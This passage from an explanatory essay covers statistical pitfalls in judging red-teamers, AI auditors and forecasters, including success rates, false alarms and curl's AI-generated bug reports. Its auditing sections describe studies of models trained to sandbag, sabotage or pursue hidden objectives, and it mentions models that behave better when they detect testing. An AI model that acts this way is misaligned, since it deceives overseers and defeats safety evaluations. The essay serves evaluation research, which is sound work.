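If everyone is equally skilled, a find is pure luck and the estimate stays at 0.1. At the other extreme, with a = 0.02, about 35 people make all 100 finds. The estimate for a person with one find is then 0.85, close to the face value of 1 and about fifty times the estimate for someone with none. A single find is therefore strong evidence of skill when most people have almost no chance of making one and a small minority make them regularly.

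A single success can be strong evidence of skill when the gap between strong and weak contestants is wide, as in a contest that HackerOne and Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 teams solved at least one of the 11 tasks. The paper's figures imply that 123 teams solved all ten of the easier tasks, and 72 of these also solved the hardest. Only two of the other 94 teams solved it, so 97% of the teams that solved the hardest task had solved all the others too. Half of the 94 never started the hardest task, but only two of the 47 that did start it succeeded. Successes weren't rare in this contest, since a third of the teams solved the hardest task, and the Poisson model doesn't apply, because a team could solve each task only once.

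Organisers have to infer the spread from the counts, and nearly all the information comes from people with more than one find. If all 1,000 red-teamers had a rate of 0.1, about five would make two or more finds by luck alone. In the example, 11 do. A simple method of estimating a and b uses the fact that a Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so any extra variance must come from differences in skill:

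**a = mean² / (variance − mean)  and  b = mean / (variance − mean)**

With the whole-number counts from the example, this gives a = 0.6 and an estimate of 0.23 for someone with one find. Removing the person with three finds lowers that estimate to 0.19, so one person's results noticeably change the estimates for 76 others.

### Finds per participant in practice

A few people do much of the work in red-teaming. In an early exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 15% of the participants made about 80% of the attacks. These figures count all attempts, whether or not they succeeded, so they show unequal effort more than unequal skill. Dziemian and colleagues found that participants' contributions followed a *Pareto distribution*, in which a small minority accounts for much of the total, and attributed this to a small number of skilled people. They also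 grouped nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. Each of the four groups that covered the most scenarios came from a single participant.

Bug-bounty programmes for ordinary software offer a better test of the gamma–Poisson model. Hata, Guo and Babar (2017), in *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs*, collected the public records of 82 programmes up to August 2015. Of 2,504 contributors, about 60% earned only one bounty, while the top 20% earned 64% of the total. The records leave out people who looked for bugs but never earned a bounty, so the model has to be fitted to people with at least one.

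The gamma–Poisson model fails this test. If 60% of the people with any finds have exactly one, the top fifth can have at most about 46% of the total under the model, however unequal the skill. They would average about four bounties each, but the real figures imply at least nine. Some of the difference may reflect effort rather than skill. In a small survey by Hata and colleagues, contributors who specialised in a few programmes typically spent days on a bug, while those who worked on many programmes spent at most half a day.

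*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found a similar pattern in the number of bounties each researcher earned per programme. Among researchers with many bounties, the share who exceed a given number falls by only about two-thirds each time that number doubles, up to around 40 bounties. In a gamma–Poisson model, that share eventually falls by a roughly constant factor with each additional find, so very prolific researchers are much rarer.

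The rule about newcomers doesn't depend on the gamma distribution. The figures from Hata and colleagues imply about 1,500 one-time finders and at least 7,000 bounties in total. By this rule, if everyone's rate stayed the same, people not yet on the lists would earn at most about 22% of the bounties in another period of the same length, compared with three quarters in the example.

An excess of prolific finders changes how to read a short record. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 red-teamers have a rate of 0.05 and the other ten are experts with a rate of 5. The mean is still about 0.1. The estimate for someone with one find is now only 0.085, compared with 0.050 for someone with none, because an expert would rarely stop at one. But the estimate for someone with three finds is 4.9, because hardly anyone except an expert finds that many. The gamma model in the example gave estimates of 0.25 for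 one find and 0.58 for three, so in a field like this its estimate would be too high after one find and far too low after three.

One remedy is to combine several gamma distributions, so that the model can include both occasional finders and a few prolific ones. *Poisson Empirical Bayes via Gamma-Smoothed Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (Kim, 2026) does this and also calculates a plausible range for each person's rate. In simulations, these ranges were much shorter than those from existing methods and contained the true rate about as often as intended. However, that success rate is an average over the whole group, so a set of 95% ranges can meet its target even if most of the misses are among the few people with the most finds.

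## What a list of finds leaves out: attempts, misses and false alarms

The gamma–Poisson estimate assumes that every campaign is equally long and every reported flaw is real, but readers can seldom check either assumption from a published list of finds. Such a list usually omits the number of attempts behind each find. It also tends to omit *false alarms*, reported flaws that turned out not to be real, just as a forecaster's list of famous hits omits predicted events that never happened. It can't include *misses*, real flaws that the evaluator failed to report, because nobody knows about them yet. Any of these omissions can make a mediocre evaluator look very good.

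### Enough attempts will produce a find

Suppose each attempt on a system succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. This gives:

**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. Someone who makes 500 attempts and publishes only a successful one is therefore publishing a result that was almost bound to occur.

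The same formula applies if 500 people make one attempt each. About five will succeed, and each of them can truthfully say they broke the system on their first try.

A red-teamer who makes ten attempts, with a 10% chance of success on each, has a 65% chance of at least one find. Another who makes 100 attempts, with a 1% chance on each, has a 63% chance. Their lists of finds will look much the same, although the first is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt. The difference may not matter to an employer who can offer unlimited attempts, but if the next system allows only five, the first red-teamer has a 41% chance of a find and the second has a 5% chance.

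The formula assumes that p is the same for every attempt. If success depends mainly on the target, repeated attempts help less than the average success rate suggests. Suppose 20% of attempts succeed. If every attempt has a 20% chance of success whatever the target, ten attempts per target will break about 89% of the targets. If a fifth of the targets always break and the rest never do, ten attempts per target will still break only 20%.

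Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this effect. They varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are and gave the model each of 100 harmful requests 49 times per setting. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed at about 20% under all but the most random settings. The share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose considerably with randomness, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Calculating either figure from the other requires knowing how the chance of success varies between requests.

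### When two success rates can be compared

Researchers often rank attack methods, and by implication their inventors, by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates is sound if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*) and measure those quantities accurately (*measurement validity*).

One of their examples fails the first condition because the two methods got different numbers of attempts. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own attack method and 31% for a leading rival. For each harmful request, they collected 392 answers with their method, picked the most promising and counted the request as a success if that answer was harmful. They collected just one answer per request with the rival method. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in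 392. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. The new method may still be better, but these two figures don't establish that. A fairer test would have collected 392 answers per request with the rival method too.

In their second example, Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine the baseline used by Chu and colleagues, who tested 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts per request but tried the unmodified requests only once each. On one of the safest models in that study, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried each of them 50 times, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two teams used different programs to judge success, so the figures are not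 exactly comparable, but much of the methods' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts rather than ingenuity.

The second condition can fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let α (alpha) be the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that the judge wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be:

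**measured rate = hα + f(1 − α)**

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different errors on each system. It counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Two evaluators can get unequal scores in the same way if the judge makes different errors on their work. For example, some attack methods tend to produce garbled answers, which automated judges may mistake for harmful ones.

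These errors distort results most on hard targets, where few attacks succeed. Suppose the true success rate is 1%, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be nearly 6%, and about 85% of the reported successes will be false alarms. An evaluator could build up a long list of mostly false finds against a very safe system unless somebody checks each one.

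An evaluator can also easily get a high success rate by using requests that the system is allowed to answer. Chu and colleagues had classed ten of their test requests as political activities that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering was clearly prohibited in one case, borderline in seven and clearly allowed in two.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply these criticisms to red-teaming that serves only as an "existence proof", a demonstration that some harmful behaviour can occur. Such a demonstration doesn't need a success rate. Problems arise when people use demonstrations to rank systems or evaluators.

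### How the brief limits the finds

Evaluators mostly find the kinds of harm they are told to look for. For their simulations, Feffer and colleagues took five briefs from real red-teaming exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. They gave all 45 briefs to the same attacking program and ran it against five models.

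Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief included examples of harm and 14.4% when it did not. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without. Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length briefs (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). These comparisons are only suggestive, because the examples and definitions came with the original five briefs, which also differed in other ways.

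The evidence about the kind of harm is stronger because the researchers assigned it themselves. The kind of harm affected the odds of success almost as much as the target model did. A typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for a typical change of target model.

More detail about the harm had no consistent effect on the success rate. For harm to autonomy, it fell from 19.2% with the vaguest briefs to 15.3% with the most specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level and then rose to 22.7%. The researchers got similar results with a more advanced model as the attacker, but they did not test human red-teamers, who may respond differently.

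Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned. The same caution applies to judging the evaluator. An evaluator who reports many psychological harms and no physical ones may be good at finding the first kind or bad at finding the second, or may simply have been asked to look for psychological harms.

### How much evidence a clean result provides

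The value of a clean result depends on how differently a procedure performs against dangerous and acceptable systems. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, turns this difference into a measure of evidence. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure produces harmful behaviour from a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. A clean result from one trial then provides:

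**evidence of safety, in bits = log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]**

One bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous, two bits quarter them, and so on. Bits from independent trials add up.

In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is therefore nine times as likely with an acceptable model, and provides log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, of evidence. If the procedure instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, a clean result would be only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model and would provide 0.58 bits. Five independent clean results would then provide 2.92 bits, still less than one clean result from the original procedure.

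If a model has an even chance of being dangerous beforehand, a clean result from the first procedure reduces that chance to 10%. A clean result from the second reduces it only to 40%, and five clean results from the second reduce it to about 12%. Two procedures with the same 90% success rate can therefore differ greatly in how much a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous. Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from real red teams.

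A success with the first procedure raises the odds that the model is dangerous ninefold, while a success with the second raises them by only about 6%, because the second also succeeds against most acceptable models. An evaluator who gets harmful-looking results from nearly every system will have a long list of successes that hardly help to tell dangerous systems from acceptable ones.

Kaur's measure is quite favourable to skilled red-teaming. If a dangerous model misbehaves on one in 1,000 of a fixed set of prompts and an acceptable model on one in 2,000, it would take roughly 4,400 prompts without misbehaviour to match the 3.17 bits from a single campaign of the first kind.

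But trials are easy to miscount. A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous answers, has completed one trial, because the prompts are not independent. A second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Anyone who counted 100 prompts from the weaker procedure as 100 trials would claim almost 60 bits instead of about 0.6.

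Fixed prompt sets have a similar problem because test designers often write many variations on one template. If 520 prompts come in families of 25, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, then by Kaur's approximation the set provides only as much information as about 150 independent prompts.

Public reports rarely contain the figures that such calculations need. Kaur reviewed nine documents from leading AI developers and found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful results and trials. Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2 shows how a count can mislead. It stated that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn an answer more harmful than a refusal, but the model had answered each prompt five times, and the report did not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers therefore know the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer, but not the share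 of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can measure misses and false alarms if they know the right answer in advance. The usual way is to plant flaws in some systems, leave others sound, and ask evaluators who don't know which is which to examine them.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a well-known test of this sort. Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of colleagues to discover it, and three succeeded. Such a test is hard to repeat because a team that has learned the answer can't take it again, and there are few expert auditors to form new teams.

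Researchers can run automated auditors as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that took the same test and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. Pooling the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%. By the formula for repeated attempts, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time, so pooling many runs helped less than one might expect. One likely reason is that a person or program still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

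The company tested two other agents. One held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious-looking transcripts for a human to review. The seven-out-of-ten score does not include the hours this review takes. The other agent wrote tests for a behaviour that the researchers had named, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Checking for a known flaw seems much easier than finding an unknown one.

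AuditBench, the set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, followed in February 2026. The automated investigator could submit ten guesses after each run, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any of them was right. A run with nine wrong guesses could still succeed, so the test measured misses but not false alarms. The miss rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

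To measure false alarms, a test has to include models without the fault it looks for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did this with five models. Two were *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on tests to hide their abilities. The other three were honest, but the researchers had given them odd habits that might arouse suspicion. After 160 hours, the human auditors had caught one sandbagging model, missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest ones. A list of their finds would have contained one impressive and genuine success. Yet they had classified only one model correctly, while someone who accused all five without examining them would have caught both sandbagging models and so classified two correctly.

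In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed earlier but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that they can't estimate the rates of misses and false alarms from a single team and so few models.

A test at Anthropic went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and left two others benign. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. Coin flips would get all five right once in 32 tries. The task was easier than the sandbagging test because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

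The agent's summaries and scores alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but averaging the results of some 2,100 conversations hid it. The researcher found that evidence by reading the most suspicious conversations. The perfect score therefore reflects the work of both the agent and the researcher, and a company that bought the agent because of that score but used it without a researcher would get worse results.

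All these tests have the same weakness, which is that their flaws are artificial. Anthropic notes that planted behaviours may not be representative of those that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues think narrowly planted behaviours may be easier to find, in which case evaluators will miss more in practice than in tests.

### How often AI-written bug reports are right

Open-source software provides evidence about flaws that nobody planted. Maintainers have to read every vulnerability report and decide whether it is correct, so they can count the false alarms. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a program and library for transferring data, which its developers estimate has perhaps thirty billion installations.

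In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, described a new Anthropic model's report on the curl code. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, which quotes him, the report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". The curl team agreed with one. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

A larger tally followed in November, after curl had joined an Anthropic service that scans open-source code. The first message from the scanner listed 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers' initial verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

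| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

By this count, 11% of the claimed vulnerabilities were real, and the maintainers rated all five low severity. In the one completely wrong report, the scanner's proposed fix would have created the vulnerability that the report described. But 41 of the 45 reports (91%) identified a genuine defect of some kind. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

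The scanner's accuracy is either 11% or 91%, depending on what counts as a find. The 11% also depends on how strict the curl team is, and the team had recently started to reject far-fetched vulnerabilities that it would once have accepted as low in severity. This change may explain part of the gap between this tally and earlier ones.

Such tallies go out of date quickly. According to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), the reports curl received had gone from "AI slop" to "high quality chaos" by about March. By the autumn, invented reports had almost disappeared, and the problem was the number of plausible ones. Curl received hundreds within a few months, all written with some help from AI. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover. Since late October they have handled the less serious ones in public, partly hoping that others will share the work.

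The curl figures are good evidence about false alarms but almost no evidence about misses. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in the code, so nobody can work out what share of the total the scanner found. Testers can measure that share by planting flaws, but only for flaws like the ones they planted.

### The case for rewarding finds

The scanner that sent curl 40 unconfirmed vulnerabilities had also found one of the project's most important recent flaws. In September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to discover a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that the maintainers had rated high severity. They confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. For curl's users, this one find could easily justify the time the maintainers spent on dozens of trivial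 reports.

An erratic evaluator can be worth hiring if finds are cheap to verify and a single one matters greatly. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a severe flaw, and a red-teamer who examines a flawed system finds the flaw 10% of the time. Each campaign then has a 5% chance of a severe find. If catching the flaw before release saves $1 million, a campaign is worth $50,000 on average. Per campaign, the red-teamer charges $10,000 and submits 50 reports that cost $200 each to check, for a total of $20,000. Hiring the red-teamer is therefore worthwhile, even though 95% of campaigns will produce no severe find.

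The argument depends on the cost of checking. If checking cost $1,000 per report, the same campaign would cost $60,000 and no longer be worth it. Rewards can also increase the number of bad reports. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026, and TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that bounties gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. Paying only for confirmed flaws does not solve this by itself, because somebody still has to read the reports that earn nothing.

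Even when the erratic red-teamer is worth hiring, a clean report from them is very weak evidence that a system has no severe flaw. They are certain to give a clean report if there is no severe flaw and 90% likely to give one if there is, so the report lowers the chance of a severe flaw only from 50% to 47%. A clean report from a thorough red-teamer who finds 90% of severe flaws would lower it to 9%. If the erratic red-teamer then makes a spectacular find, the employer may reasonably raise their estimate of the red-teamer's detection rate, but even at 30%, a clean report would leave a 41% chance of a severe flaw.

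The employer can pay for the successes without relying on the failures, because someone else can check a reported flaw. But how far a clean report can be trusted depends on how often the evaluator misses flaws. Kaur adds that if a model can detect when it is being tested and behaves better because of it, even a carefully measured miss rate will be too low.

More campaigns help if they are independent. At a 10% detection rate, it would take 21 independent clean campaigns to match the evidence from one clean campaign using the procedure in Kaur's first example. Additional campaigns provide much less evidence if they all tend to miss the same flaws, and then it is better to change the method. For example, one of the AuditBench models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator identified the bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat tools, but in 15 of 16 when Sheshadri and colleagues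 gave it a tool that tried a wide variety of prompts.

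## Judging forecasters only on the extreme events that happened

Forecasters' false alarms are even easier to overlook than red-teamers', because few people check predictions of disasters that never happened. After a real disaster, journalists look for whoever predicted it, and the experts who didn't may be blamed. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and three years later a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

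*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the choice forecasters face when people examine forecasts only after a catastrophe. Always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, and honest forecasters look incompetent. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a doomsayer who predicts a financial crisis. Nobody minds the prediction while the economy is doing well, but if the crisis comes, the doomsayer gets television interviews and book sales.

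### A hundred questions and five events

Suppose three forecasters each estimate the chances of 100 possible crises, five of which then happen. The first, an alarmist, gives every crisis a 90% chance. The second knows only that about one in 20 such crises happens, and gives every crisis a 5% chance. The third, an analyst with some insight into which crises are more likely, gives ten of them a 40% chance, and four of those happen. She gives the other 90 a 1% chance, and one of those happens.

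| Forecaster | Squared error on the five events | Squared error on all 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmist (always 90%) | 0.01 | 0.77 |
| Always 5% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Analyst | 0.48 | 0.03 |

When a crisis happens, the alarmist's squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, and the 5% forecaster's is 0.95², or about 0.90. On each of the 95 questions where nothing happens, the alarmist's squared error is 0.81 and the 5% forecaster's is 0.0025.

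The alarmist is far ahead on the five events alone but last by a wide margin on the full set. A longer record would not fix this, because 10,000 questions and 500 events in the same proportions would give identical scores. Unlike the winner's curse, which comes from noise and shrinks as records get longer, this error comes from leaving out the questions on which the alarmist did badly.

### Why the score stops being fair

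The squared-error score is normally *proper*, which means that forecasters can expect the best score by stating the probability they really believe. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is:

**p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²**

The first term covers the case where the event happens, and the second covers the case where it doesn't. The total is lowest when q = p, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. But if people check the forecast only when the event happens, the second term disappears. The remaining term, p(1 − q)², is lowest when q = 1, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% does best by saying 100%.

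Counting events more heavily, without ignoring the rest, leads to a milder exaggeration. If an event counts w times as much as a non-event, the best answer is:

**q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)**

With w = 10, a forecaster who believes 5% should say 34%. Lerch and colleagues give the general rule, which applies to any proper score and to forecasts of quantities such as inflation. The forecaster does best by multiplying the true probability of each outcome by its weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

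### A perfect forecaster in hindsight

Lerch and colleagues also simulated forecasts of a quantity that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A third of its variance is predictable and the rest is chance. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part and uses it as the forecast. An extremist knows it too, but always adds 2.5. Over 10,000 outcomes, the perfect forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the perfect forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61.

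The reason is regression to the mean. The highest 5% of outcomes average about 2.06, but only a third of that, about 0.69, was predictable, and the rest was chance. The perfect forecaster is therefore too low by about 1.4 on average, while the extremist is too high by about 1.1. In hindsight the perfect forecaster seems too cautious, although nobody could have foreseen the part due to chance.

This reversal depends on how much of the outcome is unpredictable. In this set-up, adding 2.5 reduces the squared error on the top 5% only if chance accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. A smaller exaggeration would need less noise to reduce the error.

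Real forecasts can show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model with volatility that changed over time was the most accurate overall, but a simpler model with constant volatility did better in the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth. When judged only on the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models even seemed worse at predicting inflation in the current quarter than four quarters ahead, which is hardly plausible.

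### Giving extremes more weight

People who care mostly about catastrophes can reasonably give them more weight, and some scoring rules do this while remaining proper. These rules weight a region of possible outcomes, such as inflation above 5%, and count every forecast about that region whether or not the outcome lands there.

One of these is the *threshold-weighted* score. A full forecast of inflation implies a probability that inflation will be at most 3%, at most 4% and so on. Each of these probabilities gets its own squared-error score, and the total gives more weight to the thresholds that matter most:

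**score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − I(z))² dz**

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and I(z) is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) might be 1 above some high threshold and 0 below it. Forecasters are still scored when no extreme event happens, so false alarms count against them. In the simulation, with all the weight on the top 5% of the range of outcomes, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. With the economic data, weighted scores mostly ranked the best model first again.

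For yes-or-no questions, organisers can give more weight to questions about severe events. They must set the weights before anyone knows the outcomes, and count every question whether or not the event happens.

If extremes are so rare that no outcome in the sample reaches the threshold, the best weighted score goes to whoever gave the extreme region the lowest probability, even if that forecaster badly underestimates the risk. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at telling good forecasts from bad. They conclude that scoring all available cases is arguably the only remedy for the dilemma.

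To check for bias at the extremes, Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast rather than by outcome. If someone has often given events a 10% chance, about 10% of those events should have happened. In the example of 100 questions, only 5% of the alarmist's 90% forecasts came true, while 40% of the analyst's 40% forecasts did. Grouping by outcome can make even perfect forecasts look biased. Tichy considers a supermarket that forecasts each item's average sales. Every item that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast above zero, so all of those forecasts were too high, however good the forecasting system was.

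### Success as a sign of poor judgment

The alarmist might be exaggerating on purpose, but honest forecasters can produce a similar record. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that a correct prediction of an extreme event may indicate poor forecasting ability. They explain this by how people react to *signals*, the incomplete and unreliable information available to forecasters. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, people who consider all the available information rarely predict extreme outcomes, because these are very rare. People who overreact to signals predict them more often and so are more often right about them.

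A simple example, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose outcomes average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and each signal is the outcome plus independent noise of the same size. By the reasoning behind Kelley's formula, the best forecast is half the signal. A careful forecaster uses this rule, while an overreactor takes the whole signal as the forecast. If anything above 2 counts as extreme, about 23 outcomes in 1,000 are extreme, and the two forecasters' expected results are:

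| Per 1,000 forecasts | Careful forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme predictions | 2.3 | 79 |
| Correct extreme predictions | 1.4 | 14 |
| Share of extreme predictions that are correct | 61% | 18% |
| Mean squared error | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreactor makes ten times as many extreme hits but has twice the squared error. If the two types of forecaster were equally common, overreactors would make about 91% of the extreme hits.

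The result depends on how forecasters differ. If they all react sensibly but some have better information, an extreme hit is a sign of skill. An equally careful forecaster whose signals had half as much noise would make over five times as many extreme predictions as the one in the table, and most would be correct. An extreme hit therefore counts against a forecaster only if differences in overreaction are large enough to outweigh differences in knowledge.

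In two laboratory experiments, Denrell and Fang found patterns consistent with their model. Denrell writes in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013) that participants who made wild but successful bets were on average the worst predictors. Warwick Business School reports in *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* that the wild predictions tended to come from non-conformists with a high tolerance for risk.

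*That guy who called the big one?* (Keohane, 2011) reports that the researchers also studied predictions from July 2002 to July 2005 in a Wall Street Journal survey of about 50 economists. They defined an extreme outcome as one 20% above or below the average prediction. Economists who were better at predicting extremes had worse records overall. The analyst with the most correct extreme predictions, six, had the worst record of all. His forecasts were off by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others.

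Another economist in the survey, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. Sohn attributed his prediction to a visit to a California jeans company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. The prediction helped him finish first, but in the previous two periods he had come 43rd and 49th out of 55.

### How strong the evidence is

The survey evidence is quite limited. Keohane describes the survey as half-yearly, so the data include at most seven rounds. If inflation was surprisingly high in several of them, an economist who always predicted high inflation would get several hits from one piece of luck. The most striking result also concerns a single analyst.

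The 20% threshold is rather low for an "extreme" event. If economists predict 2% inflation on average, an outcome of 2.4% qualifies. The finding may therefore not apply to real crises, which are too rare to test this with a three-year survey. With another threshold, a different analyst might have had the most hits.

The definition also guarantees part of the result. FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* points out that economists who stay close to the consensus are by definition unlikely to predict extreme events. Only bold forecasters can have extreme hits, so comparing people with and without hits largely compares bold forecasters with cautious ones. Researchers would have to compare equally bold forecasters to find out what a hit indicates about skill. If two people have each made ten bold predictions, the one with more hits is probably the better forecaster. Denrell's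 statement that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all" therefore seems too strong when the number of attempts is known.

There is good reason to be suspicious of a correct forecast when the forecaster's other predictions aren't known. Cochrane (2014) quotes a New Yorker article about the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who tracked some 300 experts' predictions over many years. Experts who foresaw the break-up of Yugoslavia also wrongly expected civil wars in Hungary and Romania. If someone expects every country in a region to fall apart, being right about one of them doesn't show much insight into that country.

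The economist Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 of a housing bust and a severe recession. Keohane lists several later misses, including a prediction that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600 in 2009, when it ended the year above 1,115. But a list of misses chosen because they are striking can mislead as much as a list of hits. The 2006 warning is also a less clear hit than it seems, because a fair grader would count an earlier prediction too. According to RealClearMarkets' *What Exactly Is Nouriel Roubini Good For?* (2010), Roubini had spent several years predicting a different crisis, in which foreign central banks would cause a run on the dollar.

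### Accuracy and usefulness

A forecaster with many false alarms can still be useful, because missing one catastrophe may do more harm than all of them. When an interviewer objected that one correct stock market forecast can bring huge gains, Denrell replied that people who rely heavily on the forecaster who made it probably won't profit overall. Whether they do depends on how much they lose by acting on false alarms.

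Suppose each of the five crises in the earlier example would cost a client $1 million, and preparing for a crisis prevents the whole loss. Preparing makes sense if the probability of a crisis is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the loss. If preparation costs $20,000 per crisis, the client should prepare for any crisis with a probability above 2%. If it costs $100,000, the threshold is 10%. The table shows the total cost of preparations and losses for a client who follows each forecaster.

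| Client's source of advice | Preparation costs $20,000 | Preparation costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (never prepares) | $5 million | $5 million |
| Alarmist | $2 million | $10 million |
| Always 5% | $2 million | $5 million |
| Analyst | $1.2 million | $2 million |

When preparation is cheap, the alarmist saves the client $3 million despite 95 false alarms. But the forecaster who always says 5% saves just as much, because 5% is above the 2% threshold. The exaggeration is useful only if the client would wrongly ignore a 5% risk. When preparation is expensive, following the alarmist costs twice as much as having no forecaster.

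The analyst is the most useful of the three forecasters in both cases, even though she gave one of the five crises only a 1% chance. Someone who judged her by that miss alone would wrongly dismiss her.

Surveys that ask for probabilities, rather than only a single best guess, also help separate forecasters who saw a danger from those who missed it. In the example with signals, the careful forecaster responds to a signal of 2 by predicting an outcome of 1, which doesn't sound like a warning. But the same forecaster would put the chance of an outcome above 2 at about 8%, and a client with cheap precautions should act on that.

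A forecast can also be useful for its reasoning. FT Alphaville argues that Roubini's 2006 speech would have helped people understand how a housing collapse could spread through the financial system even if he had been wrong about the severity of the recession. That makes the speech worth reading, but it is not evidence that Roubini's next prediction will be accurate.

### Grading "What 2026 Looks Like"

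Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is a useful test case, because *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* graded its claims one by one instead of picking out the hits. The yearly results were:

| Year | Entirely correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

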